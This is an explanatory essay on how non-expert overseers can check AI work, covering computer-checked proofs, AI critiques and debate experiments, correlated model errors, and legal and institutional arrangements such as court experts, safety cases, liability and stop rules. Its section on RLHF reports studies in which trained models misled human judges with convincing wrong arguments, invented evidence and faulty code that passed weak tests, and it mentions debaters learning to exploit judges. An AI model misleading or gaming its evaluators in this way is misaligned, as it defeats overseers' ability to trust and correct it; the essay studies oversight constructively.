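An overseer can sometimes check an answer without deciding whom to trust. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. But if an AI answers 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can check the answer in a minute.

Suppose the AI says that no such pair exists for 8,053. It is right, but checking this by hand means trying to divide 8,053 by each of the 24 prime numbers up to 89. Checking that something exists is usually much easier than checking that it doesn't. An overseer can verify a bug by running the program and watching it fail, but to verify that the program has no bugs, they would have to account for everything it might do. Radiologists have the same difficulty when an AI marks nothing on a scan.

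Checking can also be hard because the overseer doesn't understand the work. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) warns that beginners may be unable to evaluate an AI-built spreadsheet and would have to take its results on trust. A beginner could still check that a column adds up, but might not notice that the model assumes sales will grow forever. The paper also raises the problem of never-skilling, in which people who don't build models themselves never learn how.

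Ben Green's claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one therefore holds for only some tasks. It helps to ask what an overseer would have to look at to find a mistake, and whether they could recognise it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the clearest case of people safely accepting work they can't follow. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company used Lean on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

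Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about four years. Nobody has to read them, because Lean's kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects each step, has checked them all.

The computer check also exposed errors in the published proof that human reviewers had missed. Most were minor, but 34 departures from the published record needed more serious attention. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and took another route.

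A reader who trusts Lean still has to know that the formal statement says what the mathematicians meant. This takes three checks:

1. The axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote a formal statement of the same classification without proving it. To leave out proofs, he added an axiom that lets Lean accept any proposition. That suited his purpose, but with such an axiom Lean would also accept that 1 equals 2.
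2. The definitions. If someone defined "simple group" so that no group qualified, every claim about all simple groups would be true, and Lean would accept a worthless theorem.
3. The statement itself, including every condition in it.

How hard these checks are depends on the theorem. A school pupil can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In August 2026 Claude wrote a Lean proof of it in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs accepted it.

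The classification is harder to check because its statement lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and Lean needs a definition of each. If one definition were broad enough to cover every simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove but uninformative. Checking the definitions requires a mathematician but is far less work than following the proof.

韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that one of the main difficulties for a Chinese-led team working on the same classification was judging whether the Lean version was faithful to the original papers. The team's system stops and asks a person when it is in doubt. In early September, one of the researchers said a complete formal check of the classification was still very far off, but Axiom published one less than eight weeks later.

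Most overseers have nothing like Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. No program can confirm that a patient should have surgery or that a hiring system is fair, because nobody has formally defined "should" or "fair" in those cases. People have to judge such answers, and wrong answers sometimes persuade them.

### Models that learn to persuade

Companies commonly train chatbots on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that earn high predicted ratings. If the raters miss some kinds of mistake, the training rewards those mistakes too.

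Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could check the work of two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students to judge the work, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. When training the model that wrote programs, the researchers used passing two simple tests as a substitute for human approval, because the students tended to run only a few simple tests.

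Training the models raised people's approval of their output by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. People also became worse at spotting errors. They accepted 41 percent of wrong answers about passages before the training and 65 percent after it. Training on general chatbot preferences had a similar effect, raising the figure from 47 to 70 percent. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose from 30 to 48 percent.

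The judges made at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the programs. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

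These were small models from 2023, and the judges had little time. Today's models make far fewer errors for people to miss, but they also write better. Wen and colleagues found a partial remedy when they trained models on whether answers were correct instead of on approval. When those models were wrong, they misled people much less often, but this training needs a reliable source of correct answers.

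### Critiques and smaller parts

A second AI can help by writing a critique that lists specific possible faults in the first one's work. The overseer then only has to judge whether each suggested fault is real, which is usually easier than deciding whether the work contains any mistake at all. Similarly, multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI gave people summaries that other people had written to be misleading. Readers found the intended flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent of the time with AI-written critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested a model that critiques computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist.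 People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

So human reviewers were still useful in 2024, mainly for rejecting false alarms. A critique helps less when it finds nothing. The overseer must still check that there are no mistakes, and may check less carefully because the critic has already looked.

Another method is to split a task into parts small enough for people or machines to check one at a time. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes how its platform Prove2Me did this for Fermat's Last Theorem. It arranged the proof as a tree of about 29,500 smaller theorems, each with its own Lean proof. Before agents worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, and caught several false ones.

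Breaking work into smaller parts can help people too. Wen and colleagues had language models divide solutions to programming problems into simpler pieces that people could repair (*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, 2024). With this help, non-experts solved 33 percent more problems and matched experts who worked without it.

Splitting a task can hide errors in how the parts fit together. In a company's accounts, every sheet may be correct, but the total will be wrong if one sheet is in dollars and another in euros. Lean checks how the parts of a proof fit together, but most other work needs a person who understands the whole task to do this.

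### Debate between two AIs

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a more ambitious method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would have missed. For the method to work, lying must be harder than refuting a lie.

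*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), describes an early experiment without debate in which people could question an unreliable chatbot while answering hard test questions. People with the chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or unaided people. This was encouraging because they had evidently rejected some of its bad answers.

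The best-known early debate experiment is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. The debaters could read a story that the judges could not see, and a tool confirmed which of their quotations came from it. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Judges could rely on the confirmed quotations without reading the story. But an overseer often has the same documents as the AI and lacks the skill to interpret them. Later experiments without hidden information had mixed results.

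In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues studied debates about disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgments than a single AI adviser did, although it helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 human participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Each copy made three short arguments, and neither had any information that was hidden from the judge. The researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject.

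Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is consistent with an increase from 38 to 53 correct answers in a group of 92 people. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it. Hearing an opponent argue the other side seems to help judges more than being able to ask questions, at least when they don't know what to ask.

### How much of the gap closes

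Raw gains are hard to compare between experiments, because some judges start much closer to expert performance than others. A common measure is the share of the gap that a method closes:

(assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unassisted accuracy).

A result of 0 percent means the help made no difference, and 100 percent means it brought people up to expert level. A negative result means people did worse with help. Carro and colleagues did not measure how experts would do, so the table uses a perfect score as the expert level. "Before" means without the debate or adviser.

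| Judge and method | Before | After | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate about a hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% | 70% |
| People, single AI adviser (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% | 48.8% | −5% |
| People, debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence (Carro and colleagues) | 45.8% | 65.3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, debate (Carro and colleagues) | 84.9% | 90.4% | 37% |
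| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% | 79.0% | −43% |

The result depends on how accurate experts are assumed to be. If experts would score 90 percent, debate closed a third of the gap for Carro's individual judges instead of 28 percent. The starting point matters even more. Those judges began below 50 percent, partly because the researchers had chosen so many people with false beliefs. Measured from the 50 percent expected from random guessing, debate closed only 15 percent of the gap.

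The measure also exaggerates small changes when the gap is small. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six percentage points, which could be due to chance, but the drop looks large because the gap was only 15 points. GPT-5.2 gained a third as much as the individual people did, yet it closed a larger share of its gap because that gap was smaller.

Even after a debate, Carro's individual judges were wrong 42 percent of the time, far too often to rely on them for anything important. Their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, though. In the experiments where judges saw a debate about the claim they had to assess, those at least 85 percent confident afterwards were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. Only 28 percent of judges were that confident, so an overseer who relied on confident judgments would have to send most cases to someone else.

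These experiments may also have tested the wrong skill. A short argument can correct someone who wrongly believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never flew, because that person only lacks a fact. Debate might help less when an inspector lacks the years of training needed to interpret a safety test, because the inspector couldn't tell whether a rebuttal had worked.

A dishonest debater may also be able to hide a false claim in so many steps that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in time. Researchers have proposed rules of debate meant to prevent this. Others have started using debate in training, with some success, but Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

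### When an AI assists the overseer

All these methods give the overseer some kind of AI assistant, so someone has to check the assistant too. A regulator might be able to do this without being an expert. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators rarely know enough about a field to design good tests of AI in it. It proposes that experts write down their standards, an AI judge applies them at scale, and researchers compare the judge's verdicts with the experts'. In a trial on AI news reporting, the AI judges matched the experts' consensus about the quality of sources and the neutrality of answers. Those standards may be easier to write down than a doctor's or an engineer's.

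An assistant that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks will miss them. Suppose the system makes 100 errors, and the assistant catches 80 percent of the errors it would not make itself but none of the others. If the assistant would make none of the 100 errors itself, 20 get through, but if it would make half of them, 60 get through. An overseer who tested the assistant only on errors it would never make would still measure a catch rate of 80 percent.

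Language models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors.

Some variety among AI judges still helps. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate before giving a final answer. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion did not help, and outnumbered copies switched from the right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to the right one. Groups of people also gained nothing from discussion after a debate, and did best when they voted separately.

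It also matters who supplies the assistant. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A developer that supplies both an AI system and the assistant that checks it has a similar interest in favorable results, and the system and assistant probably share more errors than if they came from different developers. A rival developer would have the opposite interest, and its assistant might exaggerate faults. That is less of a problem, because the overseer can check a reported fault more easily than a claim that there are none.

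Even with good assistants, people have to decide what to ask, as they did in writing the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. They may also know things the AI doesn't, as the nurse in Nevada did when he saw his patient's catheter. They also have to decide which errors matter most, since an assistant can estimate how many cancers a screening program will miss but has no authority to decide how many are acceptable.

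People can also keep the track records that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. An overseer who can't judge an answer can record the outputs of the system and its assistant, then compare both with what happens. This works well for sepsis alerts, where the outcome is clear within days, but badly for a claim that a new model is safe to release, because people are already using the model by the time anyone knows whether the claim was right.

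## Which arrangements work when the overseer is not an expert?

Keeping records is one of several ways to oversee a system whose answers the overseer can't judge. Long before AI, courts, safety regulators and insurers dealt with technology they did not understand. We can compare their arrangements by asking what the overseer must still understand, who supplies the rest of the expertise, whether the arrangement has worked anywhere, and how it fails.

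This section applies one invented example to all the arrangements. A hospital that treats 10,000 patients a year, 200 of whom develop sepsis, buys an AI sepsis alarm. The maker says the alarm catches 80 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other patients. One night the alarm does not go off when a patient, Maria, develops sepsis, and she loses a leg. The hospital's directors, a regulator and a judge must all make decisions about the alarm, though none of them could have built it.

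| Arrangement | What the overseer must still understand | Who supplies the rest | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | What to ask, and whether the answer fits | A neutral specialist | The judge adopts a bad opinion |
| Judges with technical training | A colleague's reasoning | Scientists and engineers on the bench | Their field is the wrong one, or they have outside interests |
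| Safety case (the maker's written argument that the system is safe) | Whether each claim has evidence | The maker | It turns into paperwork |
| Licence | Whether it covers this version and this use | A specialist regulator | The product changes or escapes the rules |
| Strict liability | What safety a patient can expect | The maker, by disclosing evidence | It comes after the harm |
| Insurance | The price and the exclusions | The insurer | The insurer excludes AI or doesn't check |
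| Outcome standard or stop rule | A count and a limit | Whoever does the counting | People manipulate the count |
| Citizens' panel | The trade-off | Experts who brief the panel | The organisers choose the options |

### Experts who work for the court

Suppose Maria sues in an American federal court. Her expert testifies that the alarm was faulty, and the maker's expert testifies that it worked as designed. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge can appoint another expert who works for neither side. The judge still has to decide what to ask that expert, such as whether an alarm that met the maker's claims would have flagged a patient with Maria's readings.

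Judges seldom do this. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, reported a survey in which only 86 of 431 federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and about half of those had done it once. Yet 87 percent of the judges who answered a second question thought such experts could help in some cases. The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and some gave several reasons:

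- Fifty saw an appointment as an extraordinary step for unusual cases.
- Thirty-nine wanted to respect the adversarial system, in which each side finds its own evidence and attacks the other's.
- Fourteen said it was hard to find someone neutral.
- Fourteen mentioned payment, which usually falls on the parties, one of whom may be poor.
- Thirteen said judges often learn that they need help only when the trial is about to start.
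- Eleven said judges did not know the procedure well.

Better training would help with the last reason and perhaps with late recognition. The two most common reasons concern what judges think their job is.

A judge may need little scientific knowledge to resolve a dispute between experts. In one case, a school for children with disabilities was due to be built on a site that opponents said lay on a seismic fault. Distinguished experts on both sides contradicted each other. The judge could have ruled that the opponents had not proved their claim, but the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled it. He could see without knowing any geology that nobody had done the decisive test, so he reopened the case and appointed an expert. The expert recommended specific tests, which ruled out the danger.

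Court-appointed experts have great influence. One judge told the researchers that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case." The outcome matched the expert's advice in 51 of 58 cases and went against it in only two. Nobody checked the advice independently, so the experts may usually have been right, or judges and juries may have deferred to them whether they were right or not.

Courts still rarely appoint neutral experts. In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, Sidak (2013) drew on his own experience in the role and described the solution as rarely used. The Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, permits such appointments but reserves them for "rare and compelling circumstances". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts* objects that Rule 706 contains no such limit, and that scholars have for over a century urged judges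 to use neutral experts more.

American judges can also appoint a special master or a technical adviser. A special master, often a lawyer with a technical degree, can hold hearings and recommend findings. *Judging Patents* (Kumar, 2021) reports that judges used one in only 116 of the 5,500 patent cases that ended in 2005 and 2006. A technical adviser can explain the technology to the judge in private. The Federal Circuit requires safeguards, including a record of what the adviser taught, because it considers judges "ill-equipped" to filter out bad technical advice as they would a clerk's bad legal advice. Kumar replies that the Federal Circuit's own judges learn technology from clerks without those safeguards. This is inconsistent, but pointing it out doesn't help judges spot bad technical advice.

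Australian courts often question both sides' experts together, a method known as the "hot tub". It suits a judge who doesn't know the field, since each expert has to answer the other's objections on the spot.

### Judges who are engineers

Before 2012, Switzerland's cantonal courts heard patent cases, though some heard very few. Kumar reports that some of their judges accepted appointed experts' opinions, however flawed, and that this was one reason Switzerland created a specialist patent court with technically trained judges.

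Germany has had such judges for decades. At the end of 2024, 49 of the 88 judges on its patent court had technical or scientific training, according to the German Federal Patent Court's *Organisation*. Germany appoints them for life, with the same rights and duties as their legally trained colleagues. They need the equivalent of a technical master's degree and at least five years' work in their field, and in practice they have all been patent examiners. When someone challenges a patent's validity, three of the five judges on the panel are technical. A legally trained judge on that panel can ask a technical colleague to explain the invention as often as necessary, and nobody has to pay an outside expert.

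The evidence that these courts decide better is thin. The Swiss Federal Patent Court's *Annual Report 2025* calls its mixed panels "extremely effective", but that is the court's opinion of itself. Experience without technical training may not be enough. An American pilot programme that began in 2011 was meant to build judges' expertise in patent cases, but appeal judges overturned the participating judges' patent rulings about as often as those of other judges.

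Technical judges also have limits. An engineer who understands turbines is not much better placed than a lawyer to assess a neural network. Germany's highest civil court accepted that even the technical judges may sometimes need an outside expert (Kluwer Patent Blog, *Is the Federal Patent Court obliged to appoint a technical expert*, 2014). *Germans dominate list of newly appointed technical judges* (Klos, 2023) reports doubts about the impartiality of the first technical judges at Europe's new Unified Patent Court, because they were mainly patent attorneys in private practice. The next 21 came largely from patent offices and courts.

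Maria's case would not reach a patent court anyway. Disputes about AI turn up in medical, employment and criminal cases, so a single AI court would not hear most of them. Switzerland's use of non-permanent judges might adapt better. Of the Swiss court's 43 judges, 30 have technical training, and the court picks panel members from the field in dispute. Ordinary courts could share a similar pool of statisticians and computer scientists.

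### Making the developer prove safety

A court acts after someone has been hurt, but the hospital's directors could demand a safety case before they switch the alarm on. The maker would have to state a main claim, for example that using the alarm is safer than relying on nurses alone, and break it into smaller claims with evidence for each. One might be that the alarm catches 80 percent of sepsis cases in hospitals like this one, and another that staff will notice within an hour if it stops working. A director who knows nothing about machine learning can still ask which patients the 80 percent figure came from.

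Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988 killed 167 men. England's health service later introduced standards that require makers of health software and the hospitals that install it to write their own safety cases.

The best-known failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The defence company BAE Systems had recently written a safety case for this type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the safety case without having read any of BAE's reports. Many of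 those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could cause harm. She has also pointed out that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. A simple way to address her first objection is to pay a second team to argue that the alarm is dangerous.

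With a licence, a regulator's specialists read the evidence, and the hospital only has to check that the licence covers this version and this use. The classic success is the FDA's handling of thalidomide. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, refused to approve the sedative until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. She did not know that it caused severe birth defects, and she did not have to, because the licensing system kept the drug off the market while her questions were open.

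Licensing moves the need for expertise to the regulator; Kelsey, for example, was a doctor and pharmacologist. It protects people only from products that the regulator covers. Hundreds of hospitals had already used the Epic Sepsis Model without FDA authorisation by 2024, when the agency authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis. Like an auditor's validation, a licence can go out of date when the product is updated, unless the regulator approved that type of change in advance.

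### Liability without explaining the technology

Now suppose Maria lives in Germany and the alarm went on sale there in 2027. She knows it stayed silent, but not why. The EU has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985, which means they must pay for the harm even if they were careful. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules, states that software is a product, and makes a defect easier to prove.

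Maria must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive helps her in several steps:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a chart that shows hours of fever and falling blood pressure and no alert. The court then orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate, and can require it in an easily understandable form.
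2. If the maker does not disclose it, the court presumes that the alarm was defective.
3. The court presumes the same if the alarm broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
5. If the maker discloses everything and the case is still too complex for her, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it.

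The fifth step matters most for AI. According to an explanatory passage in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a claimant in an AI case need not explain the system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. She must argue that the difficulties are excessive but need not prove it.

The maker can rebut each presumption, for example by showing that doctors had already given Maria the right antibiotics, so an alert would have changed nothing. But the burden of proof is now on the party that has the data, whereas in the Horizon cases it fell on the sub-postmasters, who lacked the data.

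The judge must still decide whether the alarm is defective. Missing one patient does not make it so, because the maker never promised that it would catch everyone. Under the directive, the test is what safety a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the EU's top court let judges treat a pacemaker as defective because its product group had an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. Maria could make a similar argument if the hospital's records show that the alarm has missed 40 percent of sepsis cases since its last update.

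The directive covers only death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so someone rejected for a job by a biased program can't use it. A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers may be tempted to use this defence for systems that even they can't fully explain. However, a maker that controls its software can't escape liability merely because the defect came from an update after the sale.

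Member states must also write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no known progress. Finland and Sweden proposed wording that might make the fifth step easier for claimants, and Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. A patient cannot sue a private company under a directive alone, so someone in Maria's position might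 have to rely on the old law in a country that misses the deadline.

Nobody can yet know whether the presumptions will work, but there is older evidence that making companies pay for injuries regardless of fault can improve safety. American employers insure their workers against injury, and larger employers' premiums depend on their own accident records. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that deaths at work would be up to a third more common without that system. But workplace deaths are frequent enough to change premiums, whereas a company that sells an AI system with a small chance of causing a disaster may go years without a claim and then be unable to pay.

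### Insurance and promises to pay

An insurer that expects to pay for the alarm's mistakes has a reason to examine it, and the hospital can learn from the price of the cover. If one alarm costs three times as much to insure as another, the directors can take that as a warning without any technical knowledge. This works only if the insurer does examine the alarm, because, as Bauer notes, cover from an insurer that does not monitor the risk carries no information, however large the policy.

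Insurers can also leave the market. New exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and Bauer treats them as a shock that leaves providers with only their own money to back their promises. A sepsis alarm that only scores vital signs might fall outside these exclusions, but a hospital's directors would need to read the policy to know whether they are covered.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes that a direct promise to pay could show whether human oversight is real. Suppose a company sells the hospital a night service in which nurses check the alarm remotely. The directors can't see whether those nurses are paying attention, but they can ask the company to pay if its nurses miss a case. To cover the hospital's loss on average, the payment must be at least

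loss / chance of proving the failure.

If a missed case costs the hospital €100,000 and the hospital could prove the failure half the time, the company would have to promise to pay €200,000. A careless company should be less willing to sign. But some courts would cut the payment to the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to enforce a larger payment. The idea rests on a mathematical model so far.

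### Rules that work by counting

The directors could also ignore how the alarm works and look at what happens to patients. New York has tried something like this with sepsis. In 2013, after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of sepsis, the state required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols and report their results. Jeremy Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared about a million hospital admissions in New York and four other states. Deaths from sepsis fell in all five, but by the end of the study New York's death rate was about three percentage points lower than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. The rule required both treatment steps and reporting, so the study doesn't show which of the two helped.

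People can manipulate an outcome standard. When New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgeons' death rates, David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons chose healthier patients and that sicker patients fared worse. A hospital could similarly improve its sepsis figures by diagnosing sepsis less often, so someone outside the department should review a sample of charts.

A stop rule goes further by fixing the response in advance. The directors might agree, before the alarm goes live, to suspend it if it misses 16 or more of 50 consecutive sepsis patients. The table shows how that rule and two alternatives would perform, assuming 200 sepsis patients a year.

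| Suspend the alarm if it misses | Chance of suspending a good alarm (catches 80%) | Chance of suspending a bad one (catches 60%) | Time to collect the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more of 25 | 5% | 73% | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 16 or more of 50 | 3% | 90% | 3 months |
| 28 or more of 100 | 3% | More than 99% | 6 months |

A statistician has to choose the numbers once, and after that a director only has to compare a count with a limit. The drawback is that the rule acts slowly. An alarm that catches 60 percent of sepsis cases would miss about 20 of the 50 patients, ten more than it should, before the rule took effect. Someone also has to find the sepsis cases without relying on the alarm, or its misses won't be counted.

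Clinical trials use rules of this kind, partly because experts can be wrong. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. The CAST trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, and its monitoring board agreed beforehand how to judge an imbalance in deaths. The board stopped that part of the trial in 1989. The final count showed that the cardiologists had been wrong, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

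Stop rules are much weaker against rare disasters, because there is no useful count of them until it is too late. AI companies therefore tie their safety limits to test results, which need interpretation, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic showed.

Incident reporting can reveal patterns that no single hospital would see. If an update makes the alarm miss patients on dialysis, each of 50 hospitals may notice one strange case in a month, while a central office would receive 50 similar reports. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA runs it rather than the aviation regulator, and pilots who report promptly get some protection from penalties. Reports can't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. They can also end up where few people look. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the FDA had let medical device makers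 file at least 1.1 million incident reports since 2016 outside its main public database.

Automatic expiry helps when knowledge goes out of date. The hospital's approval of the alarm could lapse after a year, or at any major update, unless someone presents a new record from the hospital's own patients. The directors do not have to predict how AI will change, because the approval ends if they do nothing. Texas has reviewed its state agencies on this principle since the 1970s and has abolished dozens. But renewal can become routine. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

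Refusal is even harder once the hospital depends on the alarm. If it has cut the staff who used to watch for sepsis, its directors can't easily let the approval lapse. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. An expiry date is useful only if the hospital can still manage without the alarm.

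### What lay people can decide

The figure of 80 percent in the maker's claim depends on a choice. Suppose that the alarm has a second, more sensitive setting. At this hospital, the two settings would have these results in a year:

| Setting | Sepsis patients caught, of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 | 980 |
| Sensitive | 180 | 1,960 |

A panel of patients has no special ability to determine how many patients each setting catches, which is a question of fact. Deciding whether catching 20 more patients is worth 980 more false alarms is a value judgment. Engineers have no special authority to make it, and patients and nurses have to live with the result. Patients and nurses would still need to know the effects of false alarms, such as how often one leads to unnecessary antibiotics or draws a nurse away from someone else.

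*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries of 18 people each that tested this division of labour on AI in England in 2019. The jurors heard from experts over five days and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation scheme. In each, the most accurate system explained its decisions least. Jurors favoured accuracy in the two medical cases, but in the other two they valued explanations at least as much.

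This result is useful because many official guidelines require explanations everywhere, and the jurors drew a distinction they could defend without knowing how the systems worked. But the organisers had set the trade-off, so jurors could not ask for a system that was both accurate and easy to explain, which is sometimes possible. The juries were also only advisory, and their thirty-six members were too few to represent a country.

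Trial juries also decide questions of fact, which is harder to justify when the evidence is technical. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 criminal trials. Judges and juries agreed in about 78 percent of the trials, and they disagreed no more often when the evidence was difficult. This suggests that juries are not much worse than judges at handling difficult evidence, though both could be wrong.

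Questions of value and fact are hard to separate in practice because a technical default can contain a value judgment. If the maker ships the alarm on its standard setting and nobody mentions the other setting, an engineer has already decided how many patients it is acceptable to miss. Before a hospital convenes a panel, it should ask the maker to list every setting that trades one group's interests against another's.

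### How to catch a bad expert

In most of these arrangements, somebody without expertise still has to notice when the expert, the safety case or the adviser is unreliable. Ordinary questions can reveal some failures. In the Nimrod case, it might have been enough to ask how many hazards were still open and whether the independent adviser had read the reports. A hospital director can also trace one claim to its source. If the maker can't say who counted the sepsis cases behind its 80 percent figure, or which version of the alarm was tested, its other claims deserve less trust.

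Directors can also test reviewers, for example by planting a few errors in a copy of the safety case, as hospitals can with AI readings, and seeing whether the reviewer finds them.

Another method needs two reviewers who work separately. If the first finds *a* real flaws, the second finds *b*, and *c* flaws appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

a × b / c.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in the alarm's safety case and the other finds 10. If 8 are the same, the estimated total is 15, and together they have found 14. If only 3 are the same, the estimate is 40, and they have found 19. The director can work this out without understanding any of the flaws. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many bugs an inspection missed. If both reviewers have the same blind spots, for instance because they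 used the same AI assistant, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

A captured adviser is harder to detect, because they may be competent and still favour whoever pays them. The best evidence on a remedy comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a randomised trial with 473 factories. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

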